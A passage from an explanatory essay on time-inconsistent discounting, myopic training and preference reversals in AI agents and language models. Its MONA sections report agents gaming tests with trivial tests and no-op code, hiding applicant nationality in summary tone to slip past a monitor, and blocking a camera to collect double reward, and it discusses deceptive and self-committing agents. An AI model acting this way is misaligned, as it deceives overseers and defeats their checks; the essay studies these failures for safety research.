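for every time u in between, so that discounting back in two stages gives the same answer as discounting back in one. With d(t) = 1/(1+t), a reward two steps away has a weight of 1/3, but two separate one-step discounts give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

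When an agent gives present rewards a weight of 1, this property is equivalent to the proportional weights in Lattimore and Hutter's consistency theorem. Exponential discounting has the property, and its weights depend only on delay. Sozou's agent, which learns about the risk as it survives, also has it, even though its weights depend on the agent's age. This agent can still use a Bellman recursion, but its discount factor changes from step to step.

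### A game among successive selves

A sophisticated agent has to predict its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action for its own step and values rewards using that step's weights.

In one example, the first player can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take 1 and continue. If the game continues, the second player can take 3 immediately, or take 1 and leave a reward of 3 for the next step. The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. The second player gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1.

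| Rewards in order | Value to first player | Value to second player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | no choice to make |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first player would like the sequence 1, 1, 3, but the second player would choose 1, 3. Backward induction solves the game by finding the last player's choice, treating it as fixed, and then moving back one step. The first player therefore expects only 5 from continuing and takes the 4, which is worth 8 to it. A naive agent would continue in the hope of 9 and get 5.

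The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own action at any point the game could reach. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists for any discount functions, even with infinitely many steps, if the number of actions is finite and very distant rewards contribute almost nothing to the total.

A sophisticated agent can become more willing to continue when one of the possible rewards for continuing falls. Suppose the second player's immediate reward falls from 3 to 1. It now prefers to wait for the later 3, so the first player can continue and get 9. An agent that applied a single list of weights throughout and previously took the 4 would still take it, because none of the alternatives has improved. Lattimore and Hutter use this contrast to prove that no discount function can turn an ordinary planner into a sophisticated agent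 in general. The example also explains why a sophisticated agent might use a commitment device to make a later temptation less rewarding.

There may be more than one equilibrium. The previous section described an agent with a two-step moving horizon that could collect a reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and that waited forever. The sophisticated version does collect, but the theory alone doesn't determine when. In one equilibrium, players on odd steps collect and players on even steps wait. If the player on step 1 waited, the next collection would be on step 3, outside its horizon, so it collects 1/2. In the other equilibrium, players on even steps collect, so the agent gets 2/3 on step 2. Lattimore and Hutter note that the first player could select the better equilibrium by waiting, but they still count the problem of choosing between equilibria as a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting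 altogether.

Skalse and Abate show that even a very small task can have sophisticated policies with different values. The agent can take 1/2 now or move to a crossroads, where it can take 1 immediately or 2 a step later. At the crossroads, both options are worth 1, so a sophisticated policy can choose either. Viewed from the start, taking the 1 is worth 1/2 and waiting for the 2 is worth 2/3, so moving to the crossroads is worth 1/2 under one sophisticated policy and 2/3 under another. An even mix of these two policies is not sophisticated, because it sometimes takes the 1/2 even though moving to the crossroads is worth 7/12. To get a single answer, Skalse and Abate have the agent choose among tied actions with equal probability.

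If a task has no fixed limit on its length, a sophisticated agent may have to randomise even without such ties. In another of their examples, an agent can start a long path that pays 100 on its thirtieth step, which is worth 100/30 = 3.33. Or it can take 1 and, with a probability of 99%, face the same choice two steps later. If it expects to start the path next time, taking the 1 first is worth about 4.1, so it postpones. If it expects always to postpone, taking the 1 is worth only about 3.0, so it should start now. An agent that uses the same rule at every visit can therefore be consistent only if it starts the path with some probability between 0 and 1.

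### Building a hyperbolic value from exponential ones

Researchers have found several ways to train agents without relying on a single exponential recursion, and the resulting agents are of different types. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, kept ordinary Q-learning but ran it with many discount factors at once. Their method uses the identity

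∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt), with γ running from 0 to 1.

For k = 1, this says that the average of γ^t over all discount factors is the hyperbolic weight. The average of γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 in the previous section is a crude version with two factors. Since a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, its hyperbolic value is the same average of its exponential values. The algorithm has four steps:

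1. Choose a finite set of discount factors, with more of them close to 1.
2. Train a neural network that has a separate set of Q-values for each factor.
3. Add up the Q-values with fixed weights that approximate the integral.
4. In each state, take the action with the highest total.

Because the weights in step 3 never change, the discounting restarts in every state. The agent's preferences can therefore reverse, which makes it closest to the naive type. However, the identity holds only for one fixed policy, while standard Q-learning computes the Q-values for each discount factor using the later actions that are best under that factor. In the gym example, exercising is better under factors above 8/15, and going home is better under lower ones. With exact Q-values for every factor, the total for joining would be about 1.76, although the best plan is worth only 1. The agent would join, then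 value exercising at −1 and go home.

The researchers did not test how the agent acts when its preferences reverse. In their first test, Pathworld, the agent makes a single choice between paths, so it has no later chance to abandon its plan and cannot show a reversal. Path i has length i² and a reward of i at the end, and on each step the agent may die at a rate it does not know. When the agent's assumed distribution of risks was correct, the mean squared error of its value estimates was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. When the researchers drew the risks from a different distribution, the advantage shrank, with errors of 0.235 and 0.266 respectively.

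The researchers then added the method to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and tested it on 19 Atari games, improving the score on 14. But an agent that learned with many discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the gain came from learning about several horizons at once, which helps the network represent the game, and not from acting on hyperbolic values.

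### Learning a resolute policy

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting makes the resolute agent's problem much simpler. When the agent plans at the start, it multiplies every reward after the first by the same factor β, so β affects only the trade-off between the first step and everything after it. The best plan therefore uses a special rule for the first step and the ordinary exponential policy from then on, as *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves.

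The algorithm learns two tables of values. The first, Z, comes from ordinary Q-learning with discount factor δ. The second combines Z with the immediate reward r:

Q = (1 − β) × r + β × Z.

The agent uses Q to choose its first action and Z to choose all the others. In the 16-or-30 choice with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the payments are worth 16 and 14.25 on Tuesday under Q, and 16 and 28.5 under Z. If Tuesday is the agent's first step, it uses Q and takes the 16. If it began on Monday, it uses Z on Tuesday and waits for the 30.

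Eshwar proves that both tables converge to the correct values and tests the method on a shop that can hold two items. An item costs 5 to buy and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 a day to store. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 items a day, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The test compares the learned policy with an exact solution, using β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9.

With these numbers, the best first order for an empty shop is one item, because a second item costs money immediately and brings most of its benefit later. From the second day on, the best policy is to fill the shop to two items. An agent that used the first-day rule every day would stock only one item and make an average profit of 2.8 a day, compared with 3.8 for the resolute agent.

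That second agent would be naive. Each day it would take the first action of the plan it preferred that day, even if the plan was to stock up tomorrow, and the next day it would choose again the same way. It would use the same learned tables as the resolute agent and differ only in which table it consulted after the first step.

For more general discount functions, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, repair the recursion by giving the agent a clock. The value of an action at step t becomes

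Q_t(s, a) = reward + [d(t+1)/d(t)] × (best value of Q_{t+1} in the next state).

In the gym example, the discount factor is 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the second. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 2/3 × 30 = 4, so the agent exercises. At the start, joining is worth −1 + 1/2 × 4 = 1. The repaired recursion gives the right value for the plan and produces a resolute agent, which Moghimi and colleagues call "time-consistent" because it sticks to the policy that was best at the start.

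They also adapt the method of Fedus and colleagues. The agent still learns values for many discount factors, but at step t it weights each factor γ in proportion to its original weight multiplied by γ^t, so patient factors gain influence as the episode continues. Pitis uses the same adjustment to combine impatient and patient objectives without reversals.

Moghimi and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 Atari games, using the same hyperbolic discount function and three training runs per game. The resolute version scored higher on 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It still scored considerably higher than an inconsistent agent that could also see the time, so seeing the time does not by itself explain the result. Greater patience might explain part of it, however, because Atari scores count early and late points equally. With k = 1, the resolute agent multiplies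 next-step value by 1/2 at the beginning but by 10/11 nine steps later, while the inconsistent agent multiplies it by 1/2 at every step.

In their second test, agents saved for two financial goals, an early one that cost 100 and a later one that cost 150. When the later goal was worth twice as much, agents with hyperbolic discounting achieved the early goal more often than agents with exponential discounting. This shows impatience in the original plan. Moghimi and colleagues describe it as capturing preference reversals, but it is not a reversal in the sense used here, because their agent does not abandon its plan as the dates approach.

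### Learning an equilibrium

A sophisticated agent is harder to train because its best action now depends on its later actions, which depend on the policy it is still learning. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes a procedure for an agent that must decide when to stop a process. The agent starts out naive, learns where it would depart from its plan, and revises its earlier decisions to allow for this until it becomes sophisticated. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) also aims to learn the equilibrium, for tasks with continuous time and actions, and notes that progress on such problems has been very limited.

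Ko and Huh's method avoids learning a value function at all. It needs a simulator through which a computer can calculate how a small change at one moment affects the later rewards. Training has two stages:

1. The algorithm simulates many runs and adjusts a neural network to increase the total discounted reward. This gives a rough policy.
2. For each decision, it simulates more runs of the rough policy from the current state, with the discounting restarted at that moment. It averages over the runs to estimate how much a small change in the state would be worth. It then picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state.

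In the second stage, the agent uses its present weights to value the future but takes its later behaviour as given, like a player in the game among selves. Ko and Huh prove that the resulting actions are close to the equilibrium if the rough policy and the estimates are accurate enough. When the discount function is consistent, the same procedure approximates the ordinary optimal policy.

One test used a classic finance problem in which an investor decides how much to spend and how much to put into risky assets. With hyperbolic discounting, a separate calculation gives an almost exact equilibrium to compare the methods against. The table shows each method's average error over ten training runs.

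| Method | Error in spending | Error in investment |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.466 | 0.539 |
| First stage alone | 0.232 | 0.312 |
| Best method that fits a network to the equilibrium equations | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| Both stages | 0.0035 | 0.00000006 |

The second stage accounts for most of the accuracy. In another test, the agent had to decide how fast to consume an uncertain resource while its impatience changed over time. The full method had errors of 0.006 to 0.007, compared with 0.108 to 0.131 for the first stage alone. These results are strong for problems with known equations, but the method needs a differentiable simulator or learned model, which Ko and Huh list as a limitation. It does not yet provide a way to train a sophisticated agent without one.

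### What a hyperbolic training objective leaves open

Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximize the hyperbolically discounted total reward of each episode, always discounting from the first step. In the gym example, joining and exercising scores 1, joining and going home scores −1, and going home at once scores 0. If training finds the best policy, the agent joins and exercises. Its preferences do not reverse, even though the discounting is hyperbolic, because each step's weight stays the same throughout the episode.

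The best policy also depends on where training episodes begin, even if the discount function and rewards stay the same. Suppose some episodes begin after the agent has joined the gym, and the agent sees only where it is, not how long the episode has lasted. Exercising scores −1 in those episodes, while joining and exercising still scores 1 in the others. If fewer than half of the episodes begin at the gym, the best single policy is to join and exercise. If more than half do, the best policy is to go home from both places.

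With a clock, the agent could learn to exercise if it has just joined the gym and to go home if the episode begins there. Its behaviour after deployment would depend on when the clock restarts. The agent would exercise if the clock kept running from the moment of joining, but if the software restarted the clock after that, the agent would go home, and an observer would see it abandon its plan.

Even an agent that replans at every step may rarely reverse its preferences. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a planning agent that knew how its environment worked, at eleven settings of a hyperbolic discount parameter between 1.0 and 3.0. Ten settings produced no inconsistent actions. The agent took the small immediate rewards throughout at the lower settings and followed the patient plan at the higher ones. At 1.8, it took 200 inconsistent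 actions. At every step, it planned to take the immediate reward once more and then switch to the patient plan, but it never switched. Its total reward was 792, compared with 33,000 for the patient plan.

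## Does training for myopia produce inconsistent agents?

Some AI safety researchers want to build myopic agents, which give no weight to rewards beyond a short time limit. An agent that never gives up reward now for reward later has less reason to deceive its developers now to gain something later. But if that limit moves forward as time passes, the agent's preferences can reverse, so training for myopia might also produce an agent that abandons its plans. Whether this happens depends on what kind of myopia, if any, the training produces.

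### Three meanings of "myopic"

- **One-step myopia.** The agent cares only about the reward for its next action.
- **Episode myopia.** The agent cares about every reward up to the end of the current episode, and about nothing after that.
- **Myopic training.** The training algorithm adjusts the agent using only short-term rewards.

One-step and episode myopia describe an agent's preferences, while myopic training describes the algorithm that shaped the agent. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on AI safety, warns that "myopic training" alone does not guarantee "myopic cognition". An agent might choose well at every step because it wants that step's reward, or because it wants its developers to trust and deploy it. If both motives lead to the same actions in training, short-term rewards can't select between them.

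A short-term training signal can produce long-range behaviour. Language models, for example, are first trained to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because the people who wrote their training text planned ahead. This does not prove that the models care about later tokens.

Behaviour is not conclusive evidence of patience either. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. Suppose that pressing a button brings a reward now and a larger penalty later. An agent that avoids the button may care about the penalty, or it may have the one-step goal of not pressing buttons.

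### The one-step case

An episode-myopic agent has a fixed end, so it is consistent until the episode is over. A one-step agent is harder to classify. At step 1 it gives step 1 a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0. At step 2 it gives step 2 a weight of 1. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires the later weights to be proportional to the original ones, which here means

1 = α × 0.

No number α satisfies this, so the agent is inconsistent by their definition.

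However, it never reverses a strict preference. In the 16-or-30 choice from the first section, it values both payments at 0 on Monday, so it is indifferent between them. On Tuesday it takes the 16. It has formed a preference where it had none, which is different from wanting the 30 and then choosing the 16. The same is true of any choice still open at a later step, because the agent previously gave all the rewards at stake a weight of 0.

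The agent fails the theorem's test because every plan with the right first action ties for best at step 1, including plans that the agent will dislike at step 2. But one of the tied plans is to take the largest immediate reward at every step, and this plan is still best at each later step. Naive and sophisticated one-step agents both follow it. A resolute one-step agent could do anything after its first action, since its original weights on later rewards are all zero.

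Indifference still affects commitments. On Monday, a one-step agent would pay nothing to protect Tuesday's choice and would give up the 16 for a cent received that day. On Tuesday it would want the 16 back. It would make almost any promise on Monday for a small reward, but on Tuesday it would keep the promise only if that earned at least as much reward as breaking it.

An agent with a two-step moving horizon can reverse a strict preference. The agent in the second section that kept postponing its reward reversed its preference at every step, because each new step brought a larger payment within its horizon. It switched to preferring the later reward, whereas a hyperbolic agent usually switches to preferring the earlier one.

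### How MONA works

A purely one-step agent is of little use for tasks that need preparation. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), describes a training method from Google DeepMind that aims to keep the optimisation myopic while producing agents that carry out long plans.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that requires at least two steps and that its designers would not want. For example, an agent might write easy tests and then bad code that passes them.

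Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward plus all the discounted rewards that follow. MONA chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another AI model. The training program splits each attempt at a task into one-step episodes and adds the approval to each step's reward.

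In the 16-or-30 choice, suppose that on Tuesday the overseer gives 30 approval for waiting and none for taking the 16. The agent compares 16 with 0 + 30 and waits. It still gives Wednesday no weight, and waits only because waiting earns approval on Tuesday.

The approval must depend on how good an action looks in advance, not on what happens afterwards. Otherwise, strategies the overseer doesn't understand could earn approval just because they led to high rewards. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result, reward and approval for its action. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, and MONA does nothing to prevent this.

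The quality of the overseer's approval limits how well a MONA agent can perform. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy. This is the Bellman recursion from the previous section, with the overseer supplying the value of future steps. If the approval instead equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert.

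### What happened in the experiments

In two of the three main experiments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each episode had two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the model learned about the first step.

In the coding experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers prompted the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

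After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents scored higher on a separate set of good tests.

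In the loan experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

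The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote a favourable summary when the application described her as Welsh, but wrote that her finances needed "careful consideration" when it described her as English and nothing else had changed. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions.

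The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple agent on a four-by-four grid. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but the designers wanted only one box in the hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. The approval came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera.

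Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent fail more often, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without causing cheating. This remedy has a price for consistency. An agent that optimises over the next few steps at every step has a moving horizon, so it can reverse strict preferences unless the approval makes up for what lies beyond the horizon. It isn't always more successful, either. In one of the paper's examples, a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. The following rewards, invented here, give those totals:

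| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower one.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat, since the rewards were the same under both methods. But the researchers chose tasks in which cheating would be easy to produce and detect. In another experiment, with repeated auctions, they expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. Neither method produced stable collusion, and they reported the result as inconclusive.

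Agents trained with MONA will also usually collect less of the measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way, as in the loan experiment, and they may miss good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later judged it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and presented it as a method for much more capable ones.

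### When the overseer is a learned model

Real overseers are less reliable than the value function in Camera Dropbox. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's tone, so the cheating returned even though the optimisation was still myopic.

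In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with learned classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to the cheating strategy. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares the best of these runs with results released by the original team.

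| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval did not cheat, but it rarely did the task either. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore shows that learned approval can be too weak to teach the task in a short training run, but it does not show whether an agent trained for longer would learn the task or cheat.

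### Approval and long plans

A MONA agent has no incentive of its own to finish what it starts. It follows a long plan only while the overseer's approval favours that plan at each step, so if the overseer is time-inconsistent, the agent can be too.

The gym example shows how. Its rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. Going home earns no approval. The table adds the approval of three overseers to the immediate rewards.

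| How the overseer values the future | Joining | Exercising, after joining | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −1 + 14 = 13 | −16 + 30 = 14 | Joins and exercises |
| By 1/(1+t), expecting the agent to exercise | −1 + 2 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Joins, then goes home |
| By 1/(1+t), expecting the agent to go home | −1 + 0 = −1 | −16 + 15 = −1 | Goes home at once |

The agent is one-step myopic in all three cases, but it acts like a consistent agent under the first overseer, a naive one under the second and a sophisticated one under the third. A developer who wants the agent to keep its plans therefore needs an overseer who discounts exponentially, doesn't discount at all, or keeps rating by the weights from when the plan began.

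Overseers can also disagree with earlier ratings for reasons unrelated to discounting. A company might change its raters halfway through a project, or the raters might learn something new. Dropping the plan may be the right response to new information, but if a rater simply prefers a different plan, the agent may do the early work for both plans and complete neither.

A reader of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the method, also titled *MONA*, compared the agent at successive steps to successive generations in an economic model, each of which maximises its own welfare. In such models, one generation may want to restrict what the next can do. The team replied that they hoped for little conflict, because the overseer is supposed to make long-term plans possible, but that conflict could occur "if the overseer is bad enough".

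No experiment has measured this directly. The language model tasks had only two steps, and the approval in Camera Dropbox came from a single consistent policy, apart from the added noise. The experiments tested whether agents cheated, not whether they kept to a plan when an overseer's ratings changed.

### Myopic learners that cooperated with themselves

Myopic training can also fail to produce myopic behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action, so its reward depends on both its current and previous actions.

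| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. An agent that discounts exponentially cooperates if its discount factor, γ, is above 0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so a myopic learner should always defect, even though it then gets −0.5 a round and would get 0 by always cooperating.

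A standard learning algorithm almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner's own learning rule still had γ = 0, but many populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacement. A learner that cooperated in one round starts the next with an advantage of 1, so selecting for high reward can favour cooperators.

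Cooperation may arise because selection uses results from a longer period than the learning rule does, but it also appeared when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation and high reward tend to occur together.

Experiments with Q-learning showed that correlation can be enough to produce cooperation without any population. With γ = 0 and occasional random actions, 10 of 30 learners cooperated most of the time. Whenever defecting began to look better, the learner switched to it. Its next defections then followed earlier defections, so they earned only −0.5, which brought its estimate of the value of defecting back down. The result depended on a special starting point, which included an invented memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without that starting point,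 the learners always defected.

The cooperating learners do not show time inconsistency. They were trained with a discount factor of 0, but they cooperated steadily, as a patient, consistent agent (an exponential discounter with γ above 0.5) would in this game. Setting a low discount factor may therefore not be enough to make an agent myopic. Developers who train several versions of a model and keep the best one also select between whole policies, which could in principle have a similar effect, although the test involved far simpler learners.

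Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the reward for cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the standard algorithm in most settings, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated more than half the time.

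In a simulated news service, recommendation systems learned to predict which articles users would click on. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The remedy, context swapping, did not noticeably reduce this change.

### Reasoning about other selves

Even an agent that cares only about the present might act for the sake of other times because of how it reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point of reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. The safe, myopic choice is to press it. Not pressing it represents deception, since a deceptive agent gives up reward now for more reward later.

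Suppose the agent believes that the agents in other episodes reason exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed too, so its total for the episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor also refrained, so its total is 0. It therefore refrains, even though it gives later episodes no weight. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

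Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. If pressing the button at any time imposes a penalty of 10 on every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past that step expects to lose more than 1 by pressing.

A second thought experiment has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the present agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the present agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that considers only the effects of its action presses STOP. But the agent might suspect that its past self is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. A past self would prefer a successor that presses DEFERENCE, so the agent might press it to improve its chance of existing. This resembles keeping a promise to an earlier self after the benefit of making it has passed. In the essay, pressing DEFERENCE counts as a failure because a deployed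 agent might defer in this way to the goals of its earlier versions.

The essay proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of choosing that ignores such considerations. An agent that followed it would always defect against copies of itself and could not precommit. Such reliable myopia would rule out some of the reasoning that helps an agent keep commitments. It may also be unstable, because an agent that considers only the effects of its actions can sometimes do better by changing how it reasons. A strictly one-step agent would have little reason to make that change unless it benefited immediately.

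These cases are arguments about idealised reasoners, and the essay reports no experiments. A comment on it argues that the usual training methods reinforce individual actions, so they reward defection if the training includes such situations. Selecting between whole policies, as in Krueger's populations, could favour cooperation instead.

### Do capable agents need to care about the future?

A common objection to myopia is that useful work requires long-term planning, so training for competence will produce agents with long-term goals whatever the developer intends. MONA responds that an agent can plan for the long term without valuing long-term outcomes. For example, it can predict what will happen next month and use that prediction only to choose an action that an overseer will approve today.

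Critics doubt that approval gives an agent enough guidance. In the discussion under the blog post, one reader worried that an agent trained for approval would learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. The team replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the wrong link, but would see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The team also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many such errors.

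Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions. The team answered that judging an action is often easier than thinking of it, and that MONA agents in both language model experiments improved on the true measure of success during training. This is a good reply for tasks where the overseer can see a step's value in advance, but it is weaker for tasks like Go at the highest level, where the best move may look like a mistake.

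The hardest version of the objection is that a capable agent might use its foresight to reason about its own goals and construction, then take a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that this is possible. MONA's training gives the agent no incentive to do this, but the kind of agent that performs well in training might also think it a good idea.

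## Do language models show preference reversals?

Researchers have asked language models many questions such as "$1,000 now or $2,000 in a year?", and the answers often follow a hyperbolic curve. Such a curve implies that the models' preferences will reverse, but most of these experiments could not have detected a reversal because the smaller payment was always available immediately. The evidence is therefore much better about how patient models are than about whether their preferences change as a date approaches.

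### What a valid test needs

A reversal test uses two rewards with a fixed gap between them and changes only the delay to both. For example, a researcher could ask a model these two questions:

| | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Near question | $100 today | $120 in 1 month |
| Far question | $100 in 12 months | $120 in 13 months |

A model that takes the $100 in the near question and the $120 in the far one reverses its preference, as most of Kirby and Herrnstein's subjects did. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal.

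One pair of answers is not enough to show a preference reversal, because language models choose partly at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) explains that a model gives each possible next token a score u and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, if the score for "A" is 0.2 higher than for "B" and no other answer is likely, the model picks A about 55% of the time, so two answers to the same question disagree about half the time. Researchers therefore need to ask each question many times or, if they have access to the model's internals, read the scores directly.

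Randomness also affects what counts as a reversal. If a model's scores are exponentially discounted values, delaying both payments further shrinks both scores by the same proportion. The difference between the scores therefore shrinks, and the choices drift towards an even split. The share of answers favouring the $100 might fall from 80% to 60% even though the preferences are consistent. It should never fall below 50%, so a clear reversal requires the majority to change sides.

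A bias towards one position in the list can change which option the model chooses most often. Suppose that without this bias, the $100 would score 0.5 higher than the $120 in the near question and 0.2 higher in the far one, and that the bias adds 0.3 to whichever option comes second. If the $120 always comes second, the $100 wins the near question by 0.2 and loses the far one by 0.1, which looks like a reversal. If the $100 always comes second, it wins both. A valid test therefore has to present the options in both orders.

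Buchanan and Foster found position bias when they asked models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, and the bias affected choices mainly when two options were almost equally good, as they often are in reversal tests.

Even a test that passes these checks doesn't identify the cause of a reversal. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that reversals can come from an agent whose discounting seems to vary at random, as well as from quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

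A full test for preference reversals has to include the moment when the date arrives, because Halevy's experiment with students showed that people who treat near and far dates differently on one day do not always abandon their plans later. For a language model, that moment comes when the prompt gives a new date. If the model's earlier plan is still in the conversation, the model may repeat it just to match the text, and so behave like a resolute agent. In a fresh conversation, the model has no record of the plan. Researchers would need to test both versions.

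### The hyperbolic curve in GPT-4o

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay of n months, they estimated M(n), the multiple of $1,000 at which the model was indifferent between the two payments. The model's weight on a payment n months away is then 1/M(n). For example, if a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in ten months, its weight on a payment ten months away is 0.5.

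For GPT-4o, a hyperbolic function fit these weights closely and an exponential function did not. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse. This trend applies only to models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the researchers excluded the rest.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The shape of the curve isn't enough to show this, because a hyperbolic curve can be very steep. With k = 1 per month, a payment delayed by a month loses half its value.

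A hyperbolic curve predicts reversals. A model with k = 0.1 per month, for example, would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, but would wait for the $1,500 if both payments came a year later.

But a model could give the same answers and never reverse. Because the sooner payment was always immediate, the delay to the later payment was also the gap between the two. A model might choose based only on this gap, taking the later payment only if it added simple interest of at least 10% per month. It would then be indifferent when the later payment was M(n) = 1 + 0.1n times the sooner one, which gives the same hyperbolic curve. This model would choose $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, because the later payment would have to be at least $1,600, and it would make the same choice if both payments were a year further away. Only questions that delay both payments can distinguish it from a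 hyperbolic discounter.

### Patience and deadlines in Qwen3 and other models

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, in detail. The model has four billion parameters and answers without a separate reasoning stage.

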